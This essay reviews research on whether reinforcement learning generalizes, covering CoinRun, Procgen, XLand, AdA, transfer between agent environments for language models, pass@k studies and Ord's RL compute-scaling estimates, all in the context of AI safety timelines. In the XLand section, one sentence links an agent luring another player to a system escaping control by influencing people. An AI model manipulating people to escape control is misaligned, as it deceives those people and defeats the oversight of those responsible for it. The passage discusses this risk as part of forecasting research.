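In Breakout, after 3 million frames, the experienced network scored 216 and the fresh one 29. Pong was among the 13 games the experienced network had already trained on, so it could presumably reuse what it had learned about tracking a ball. It also learned Video Pinball and Star Gunner much faster. It had a small early advantage in Krull and Road Runner and no significant one in Gopher. It did worse in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set, scoring 23 after 10 million frames against the fresh network's 34. Parisotto and colleagues also found that training for too long on the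 original games made transfer worse.

*Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) describes a similar test with 12 target games. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on the new game, helped in only five. The paper's own method, which freezes the old network and attaches a new one that can use the old one's features, helped in eight games and hurt in two.

The worst figures come from *Progress & Compress* (2018), where agents learned Atari games one after another. Two versions of elastic weight consolidation lowered final performance by more than 40% on average. This method protects old skills by resisting changes to the weights they depend on, so at least part of the loss came from that resistance. Plain fine-tuning helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as the number of games grew.

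In these papers, earlier training helped agents learn some games, made little difference with others and hindered a few. It seems to have helped most where the games looked and worked alike. Ord's summary, that training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another, is therefore too strong. The results still partly support the sceptics, because a company can't count on earlier training to help if it helps only with very similar tasks.

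### The generalization gap

Atari also hid a more basic weakness. Each game starts in the same way every time, so an agent can do well by memorizing what to do and when. To find out how much an agent has memorized, researchers train it on some levels of a game and test it on others:

generalization gap = score on training levels − score on unseen levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could make as many levels as they liked and knew which ones the agent had seen. They trained each agent for 256 million steps in total, on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The table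 gives the results for the better of the two network designs they compared in full.

| Levels in training | Training levels solved | Unseen levels solved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |

An agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them in the same number of steps, so an agent with only 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times. In this game, spreading the same amount of practice over 16,000 levels instead of 100 lowered the score on the training levels by about one point and raised the score on new levels by 31.

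A small gap doesn't guarantee good performance on new levels, however. With the weaker network design, the gap also shrank to less than 2 points at 16,000 training levels, but the agent solved only 88% of new levels. Standard methods of discouraging memorization helped when the agent trained on 500 levels, and adding randomness to its actions helped more than any of them.

Other games needed more levels. Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in random mazes, where the agent sees only the squares around it and must remember where it has been. After training on 8,000 mazes, an agent solved 98% of those and 83% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

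OpenAI then extended the test to a set of 16 games called Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. The agents memorized small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many games, training on more levels eventually raised scores on the training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues think this happens because a large set includes enough easy levels to prepare the agent for the hard ones.

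Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the Atari arrangement by starting each episode at level 1 and letting the agent advance only when it finished a level. In most games, agents seemed to make good progress through the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the same agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. Much of what looked like a limit of RL in the Atari years may therefore have come from training on one fixed sequence of levels.

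Larger networks also generalized better, even though they have more room to memorize. The small network design that researchers often used for Atari almost completely failed to train on the varied levels.

Procgen measures a limited kind of generality. Every agent was trained and tested on a single game, with levels generated by the same program. Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether skill at one of the 16 games helps with another.

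### XLand: varying the game itself

DeepMind took that further step with a simulated 3D world called XLand. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a landscape, a game, and the other players. A game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as being near a purple cube, or holding a yellow sphere while out of an opponent's sight. Combining relations with "and" and "or" yields more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The agent receives its goal as an input, so it has to work out how to achieve the goal but not what it is.

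Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. At 7.5 steps per second of game time, that is more than 800 years of play. The training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. When Stooke and colleagues removed this selection from a simplified version of the system, scores on the agent's weaker tasks fell by about 65%. One would expect a large effect from the arithmetic of pass/fail rewards.

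The main test combined 1,678 held-out pairs of landscape and game with seven sets of other players, making 11,746 tasks. The agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and the rest appear to have been impossible even for a person. But "some reward" can mean satisfying the goal for a single step out of 900, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The median score was 112%, but this was measured against the best mixture of DeepMind's own earlier agents. Still, the agent had never practised these tasks, and no Atari agent had done anything comparable.

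The 42 hand-designed tasks are more revealing, because the generator would never or only very rarely produce many of them. The agent could play Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek without having trained on either game, though its training had included elements of both. In one task the target stood on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation the generator never creates. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. DeepMind says such behaviour often looks accidental but occurs consistently.

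The agent failed at other tasks. When the target lay across a chasm, the agent walked into the chasm and was stuck there for the rest of the episode. No training landscape had contained a pit without an exit, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent had come to act as if it could never be trapped. It also failed when it needed several ramps in a row. In another task, a second player followed the agent around, but the agent never led this player onto a particular floor, which would have earned it the reward.

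That last failure bears on the argument about danger, because a system trying to escape control may need to influence people who have aims of their own. But after another 100 million steps of training on an easy version of the task, the agent reliably lured the other player to the right place. Across a range of the hand-made tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the average score from 39% to 77% of a generous upper limit, while agents that started from scratch reached 9% and usually earned nothing. DeepMind reports that this training took 30 minutes, but in that time the agent went through about five months of play. Broad practice allowed the agent to learn new skills with far less extra training, but it still needed a simulator in which to practise them.

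### AdA: learning during the test

The XLand agent could master an unfamiliar task only if its weights changed. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried to train an agent that could learn such a task with fixed weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the resulting agent, AdA.

They first added a new kind of rule to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The system often hides some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. The agent gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between trials even though the world resets.

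This arrangement deals with the problem Ghosh and colleagues found in their guessing game, where the agent never learned to recover from a wrong guess. AdA can't memorize the answers, because the rules keep changing and it can't see them. The best policy in training is to try something, remember what happened and use it in the next trial, which is also useful in tasks the agent has never seen.

AdA's training pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. It improved with more trials on over 80% of them. It kept improving with up to 13 trials, which take less than nine minutes in total, although it had never had more than six in training.

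On 30 tasks designed by hand, the team compared AdA with human players who had practised the controls. AdA's median score rose with the number of trials at least as steeply as theirs. The comparison slightly favours AdA because the players complained of lag. It also doesn't count AdA's earlier training of 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, in worlds with the same physics, kinds of object and language for goals. People also solved some tasks that AdA didn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in the generated tasks.

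*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports a direct test of breadth, comparing otherwise identical agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks and on the full 25 billion. The larger pool gave better results on held-out tasks, especially the ones agents found hardest, and larger networks gained more from it than smaller ones. Surprisingly, 200 million tasks were not enough, although most of them must have been slight variations on one another. Selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability also worked much better than sampling them at random.

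AdA is good evidence against the claim that RL can teach only fixed routines, because it learned a way of finding things out that also worked under rules it had never encountered. But AdA doesn't learn continually. Its memory is wiped at the end of each episode and its weights stay the same, so it would have to discover the same rules again in the next episode.

The agent's skill was also limited to roughly the kinds of tasks its generator could produce, as the XLand agent's had been. Testing an agent on held-out tasks from the same generator can show that it hasn't merely memorized its training tasks, but not how it would do in an environment from another source, which is what an AI system operating freely in the real world would face.

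### Agents that already know something

Nearly all these agents began with random weights. A person who picks up a new video game already knows that keys open doors, fire is dangerous and gaps in the floor should be avoided. These agents have to learn all of this from reward, along with how to see. Some of the 10,000 levels an agent needs in Procgen must be spent learning things that a language model has already learned from text, so results from these games probably overstate how much variety RL needs when it starts from a capable base model.

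Experiments in games may understate the difficulty of making RL general in one respect, because their environments are easy to produce. A program can generate 10,000 levels of a platform game at almost no cost, and XLand's generator can supply billions of tasks. Nobody has a generator for lawsuits or product launches that captures how each one differs from the next. If RL on such work needed even a few hundred realistic and distinct environments, building them could take longer than the training.

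Research has moved towards agents that start with knowledge. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analysed more than 2,000 publications on RL environments and found that the field had split into two branches, one dominated by language models and one where researchers still work on generalization within particular domains. They also note that many agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark still fail after minor changes to their surroundings, which is the weakness that CoinRun exposed.

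SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in 2025, belongs to the first branch. It uses Google's language model Gemini and can navigate and solve problems in several 3D virtual worlds, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games hadn't succeeded. A single network had already played 57 Atari games, but his claim is fair if success means playing games that were not in the training. Togelius also described playing in real time from the screen image alone as "hard mode", and said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

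Commercial games are a better test of generality than XLand in one way, because different studios make them, with different rules, controls and artwork. An agent that copes with a game it has never played can't be relying on patterns specific to a single generator. But a good result would be harder to interpret, because Gemini's training data contains a lot of text about games, probably including guides to many that researchers might use as tests. If SIMA 2 does well in an unfamiliar world, its success may be due to pre-training, its later training in other games, or both.

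## Experiments with language models: transfer and new abilities

Researchers have trained language models with RL in one environment and tested them in others, to separate the effects of RL from those of pre-training. They have also compared models before and after RL, to see whether it lets a model solve problems it could never solve before or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve sometimes.

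### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in four text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a grid, and a careless push can leave the box permanently stuck. ALFWorld has household chores, and SciWorld has similar but harder tasks in a laboratory. Each run trained the model in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others.

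The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its performance there could hardly get worse. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on examples first, using expert demonstrations for SciWorld and the model's own attempts for ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent, with the score in the training environment in bold.

| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
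|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

On average, RL raised scores by 36 points in the environment where the model trained and lowered them by about 4 points in each of the others, where all 12 scores fell.

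Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment with a different starting model, which had seen no examples and had only 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The losses were larger. Training in ALFWorld cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%, and training in WebShop cut the ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%. Outside the training environment, scores rose only in Sokoban, by 1.5 and 0.3 points.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the evidence from Shenfeld and colleagues that RL causes little forgetting. The model had learned WebShop in only 20 steps, and such a recent skill may be easy to disrupt. But the ALFWorld score also fell by more than half, and nobody had trained the model on ALFWorld before the experiment.

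Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, got better results from two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They also used WebShop and ALFWorld, and added SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). These are the scores of the larger model:

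| RL training in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

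Of the 20 scores outside the training environment, 15 rose. The average gain outside it was 3.4 points, compared with 41 points in the training environment. For the smaller model, the gains were 3.3 and 51 points.

The average is small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, and training in BabyAI lowered it by 18. In the transcripts Xi and colleagues examined, the starting model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, which brought up irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked the right item from the results. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and so failed to produce valid actions in WebShop, which doesn't provide one.

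The two studies' results conflict even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score from both of Liu and colleagues' starting points, but raised it for both of Xi and colleagues' Qwen models. Many things could explain this, since the studies used different model families and set-ups. One possibility is that the Qwen models had no previous practice in any of the environments, so training in one could teach them skills that all the environments require, such as giving commands in the right format and reacting to the replies. Liu and colleagues' models had already had some of that practice. In both studies, the effect on other environments was small compared with the gain in the training environment, so neither supports the hope that practice in one environment makes a model competent in general.

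Transfer to new tasks in a familiar setting is much stronger. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion weights that learned to use a search tool from a single set of questions. Its average score across seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in its training, rose from 9.2% to about 27–31%. These results resemble those of game agents tested on new levels of a game they had practised, where the generalization gap can be small. They provide little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar kinds of work.

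### Learning to predict an environment

The most encouraging transfer result comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models. In the experiment, a model was trained to predict how an environment would respond to an agent, and took no actions itself. In the terminal version, the model sees the history of a session and the next command, and has to write what the computer would print. For instance, if the command requests a page from a server that never started, the model has to work out that the request will fail and which error message will appear.

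The Qwen team used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model on terminal data alone, then tested its predictions in four areas. Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the real output.

| Area | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (training data) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
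| Tool use | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The gains in software and search were about four-fifths as large as the gain in the terminal. The Qwen team concludes that RL strengthened general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. That may be right, but part of the gain could have more mundane causes. Software agents spend much of their time running terminal commands, so those two areas overlap. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, and the scoring rewarded some of the same qualities in every area, such as completeness and correct format, so the model may have learned early on how to write predictions that score well.

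This experiment trained a model to predict environments, not to act in them, so it is not direct evidence that an agent's skills transfer. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to such evidence. The Qwen team again used RL to train a 35-billion-weight model on prediction, one response at a time and without tools, then tested it as an agent with no further training. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer terminal), from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and from 33.4% to 46.2% on WideSearch (collecting facts from the web). It also improved on four other benchmarks, three of which were of a kind that the Qwen team says the prediction training did not cover.

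The agent's reasoning suggests how this worked. Before acting, it often predicted what would happen, and the accuracy of these predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training. In a task that involved setting up a mailing list, the trained model predicted that the mail server would reject an unknown address before looking up where to send the message, so it fixed the list of addresses. The untrained model assumed the opposite order and kept changing the wrong settings until time ran out.

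Foreseeing consequences is useful in almost any task, so this is a plausible way for RL to produce broad gains. But the only comparison was with the model before training, so it's unclear whether spending the same compute on practising the tasks themselves would have achieved more.

### What seems to govern transfer

Transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, but tasks that look alike may differ in ways that matter for transfer. SciWorld is close to a harder version of ALFWorld, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it only to 13.0%. Training in SearchQA helped with WebShop because both reward a well-chosen search.

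Liu and colleagues think that training preserves other skills better in environments that give the agent more to read and require longer plans. Descriptions of the situation average 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and 3,114 in Sokoban. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the researchers tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than after ordinary RL, 3 were lower and 1 was the same. But 14 of the 15 were still below the starting model's, so the added details mostly reduced the decline rather than preventing it.

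Letting the model reason in words before each action also helped it keep skills. After training in ALFWorld, the model that had learned from examples scored 30.5% in WebShop if it reasoned and 1.0% if it didn't. In ALFWorld itself, one model did slightly better without reasoning. A model that acts without reasoning can apparently learn reactions that work only in one environment. But models trained in WebShop did better in Sokoban without reasoning.

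**Coverage before RL** affects how well a skill survives training on another task. Training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% in a model given no WebShop examples beforehand, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in a model given some. The examples were the model's own attempts, including failures, so mere exposure seems to have been enough. The examples didn't include Sokoban, and they made the Sokoban result worse. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score rose slightly in the model without the examples but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with them.

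Transfer also depends on the knowledge a task requires. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the larger model improved in TextCraft and BabyAI after training in any other environment, and they note that these two depend less on specific background knowledge. It improved less consistently in SearchQA and ALFWorld, which also have stricter rules for how the agent phrases its actions. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that RLVR has worked less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, and connects this to what the models learned before RL. That could be another reason Liu and colleagues, who used Llama, found so little positive transfer.

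Variety is the obvious remedy for narrow training, and Xi and colleagues found that a model can learn new skills while largely keeping old ones. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, although scores in SearchQA and ALFWorld sometimes fell along the way. But the model had trained in all five, and five is very few compared with the thousands of levels that game agents needed, or the thousands of environments that companies now build.

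The **order** of training can make a large difference to skills outside the training. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat one trained in the reverse order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10.0 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues explain this as progress from easy to hard, and training on easy tasks first usually gave the best results within a single environment too. A simpler explanation may be that the model learns a bad habit in BabyAI, which SearchQA can correct only if it comes afterwards. In another pairing, training in TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but adding BabyAI afterwards lowered it to 23.0.

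### Many attempts at the same problem

A model that solves a problem after RL may have learned something new, or it may have been able to solve the problem all along, but only rarely. To find out, researchers give the original model many attempts. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

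pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the probability p of solving a problem in one attempt is 0.01, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, so pass@256 is about 92%.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and after RL a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 1% to 54%. But the base model would solve more problems when each model gets 92 or more attempts, and with 256 attempts it would solve about 92 problems while the RL model would solve only 60.

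Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their tests. They compared Qwen and Llama models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The RL models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

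With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number in a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, as one would expect if RL had only made existing solutions more common. The RL model lost coverage partly because its answers were less varied. Making them more random helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead at large k.

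Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL could also expand what a model can solve, and suggest that better exploration or practice in interactive environments might.

### Replies and newer results

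The main reply was ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model with RL for much longer than usual and reported that the model could then solve problems it could not solve before. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) has since tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

Yang divides each model's improvement into three parts: answering more often before running out of tokens ("finishing"), being right more often when it does answer ("reliability"), and solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts ("reach"). Because eight failures can be bad luck, Yang subtracts from reach the earlier model's score on problems that the RL model failed eight times. On physics problems, with the token limits used in training, finishing contributed 1.7 points on average, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach contributed at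 most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. With more attempts, most were no longer solved by the RL model alone, and some differed only in how the answer was written. Only five remained. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers. But the definition of reach is strict, because it excludes problems on which the earlier model ran out of tokens in some attempts and was wrong in all the others. If those count as unsolved by the earlier model, ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points.

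Yang's figures also test transfer, because all 20 models trained on competition mathematics and nearly all had little or no physics in their RL training. RL raised reliability in physics by about 3 points on average, and it did so for all 16 models whose earlier version usually had enough tokens to finish. The gain is modest, but more consistent than any in the experiments with agents.

These results do not clearly show that pre-training supplies the skill. Yang compared the RL models with models that could already reason at length, and several of those were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through extensive RL. An ability they already had may therefore have come from RL on another model. Most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments avoid this problem because they start from ordinary base models.

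Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a much larger expansion. Their method targets problems from which a model learns nothing in ordinary RL because all its attempts fail. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, followed by RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

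So a few demonstrations may be enough for RL to learn to solve new problems. But RL didn't find the new solutions on its own, and the method needs a teacher that can already solve the problems. This requirement is a serious obstacle for abilities that no person or model has yet, though not for a company that wants to improve a small model.

Two other recent papers give examples of the narrowing and of the importance of demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that RL does not expand a model's abilities. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a fall that could be a single problem. Solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give the same two figures. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*,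 tested models on diagnosing failures in AI training runs. Fifteen steps of RL raised the base model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314, while training on 1,200 correct examples raised it to 0.785. RL after the examples added only a little. Fifteen steps is a very short run, but the result fits the idea that a model learns little from RL when it seldom succeeds.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as still open, and its subtitle credits RL with "a few decisions the base model would not make". On present evidence, ordinary RL on mathematics mostly makes models of this size more reliable. Reports of clearly new abilities depend on longer training, outside help or a looser definition of what the earlier model could do.

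### Where general competence comes from

The argument for longer safety timelines assumes that general competence must come largely from RL. If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, that assumption is doubtful, because the abilities would already be present after pre-training or training on demonstrations. It is therefore hard to cite Yue and colleagues as evidence that RL is weak while also arguing that dangerous competence has to wait for RL to create it.

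A sceptic can answer that an ability which appears once in 256 attempts is useless to an agent working alone. In mathematics a program can pick out the one correct answer, but an agent that is negotiating or moving money usually gets a single attempt. On this view, RL still has to make models reliable. How long that takes depends on whether reliability transfers between tasks. The gains in physics after training on mathematics suggest that it does to some extent, but the losses in WebShop and ALFWorld show that training in one environment can make a model less reliable in another.

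If RL does add new abilities, the claim becomes stronger, and it matters more whether those abilities transfer. But it would also mean that RL can take a model beyond what people have written down, as it did in Go, which would be a safety concern.

The distinction between new and more reliable abilities becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about once in 28,500 attempts, so even its pass@256 is below 1%. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. This counts as a new ability under the pass@k test, though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the effect is usually less extreme. Still, a finding that RL adds no new abilities on short mathematics problems doesn't rule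 out new abilities on projects that last for days.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest models, which are far larger than most of the models tested here (1 to 35 billion weights). Size made little difference to average transfer in Xi and colleagues' experiments, but they compared only models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. In Yang's physics tests, reach was 0.9 to 1.3 points for models with at least 7 billion weights and between −0.7 and 0.7 for those with 4 billion or fewer. Larger models might therefore gain more new abilities, but the differences are tiny, and the largest model's figure fell from 1.3 to 0.4 when Yang used another method of grading.

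The amount of training differs even more. In ALFWorld and WebShop, Liu and colleagues' models made about 19,000 attempts per run, less than half a percent of the 5.3 million in DeepSeek's experiment. A larger model can also solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more successes to learn from. Experiments with small models and short runs could therefore underestimate both the abilities RL adds and the damage it does to existing habits at the scale of the leading companies.

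## Scaling measurements: what more RL compute buys

Researchers estimate the effect of spending far more on RL by plotting a model's score against the compute used to train it and seeing how fast the score rises. In the best-known analysis, Ord argues that RL compute improves models so little that companies will soon be unable to afford much more of it.

### Comparing two slopes

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute spent on RL and the other against the compute o1 used to answer the questions. Both graphs had a logarithmic compute axis and spanned about a hundredfold increase in compute. The points lay close to straight lines, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

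Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the two lines. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the slopes are

inference: (80 − 20) ÷ 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase

RL: (66 − 33) ÷ 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16.5 points, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points, so he gets four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. He checks this against a later OpenAI chart, which shows scores on another version of the AIME during RL training of o1 and then its successor, o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points per increase,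 which implies about 7,400 times the compute for a 60-point gain. Ord's 10,000 is therefore a rounded figure, but the slopes from the two charts are close.

If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain, then the RL multiple is the square of the inference multiple, and ten times more RL is equivalent to about three times more inference (√10 ≈ 3.2). OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 at different answer lengths fits this. By Ord's account, o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on a test of software repair and one of graduate-level science. This result adds little independent support, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and notes only that the result is what one would expect from another tenfold increase.

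Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. For example, he compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it probably came from. For answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer, and those extra tokens add to the cost of every use.

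### A million times for one GPT-sized step

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Ord estimates that getting a similar boost from RL would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Two earlier studies estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases, to match the effect of 100 times more training compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same boost, which makes six.

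Ord calls this an educated guess, and small errors in the exponent change the result a lot. With the unrounded slopes from the o1 graphs, RL needs 1.8 times as many tenfold increases as inference, and the answer falls to about 300,000. The first exchange rate is even less certain, because one of the two studies behind it was about programs that play board games and neither measured a reasoning model.

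### What the next tenfold increase costs

RL can scale this badly and still be a bargain, as long as it is a small part of the training bill. If r is RL compute divided by pre-training compute, then a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

Ord supposes that RL added about 1% to the cost of training o1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail for a better-grounded figure. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the RL in DeepSeek's experiment at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. At the other extreme, a chart in the July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that Elon Musk's company xAI had spent as much compute on RL as on pre-training.

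| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ord's figure for o1) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek's experiment) | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% (Grok 4) | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

In the first row, OpenAI pays about 10% more for training and gets a model that needs a third of the tokens for the same result, which is an excellent deal for a company with so many users. By the fourth row, the same improvement costs 5.5 times as much as the entire previous training run.

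Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase, starting from Grok 4, would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 chips, and he calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five 200,000-chip data centres and using five years of the world's electricity to run them. He expected cheap RL to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5, and then no more.

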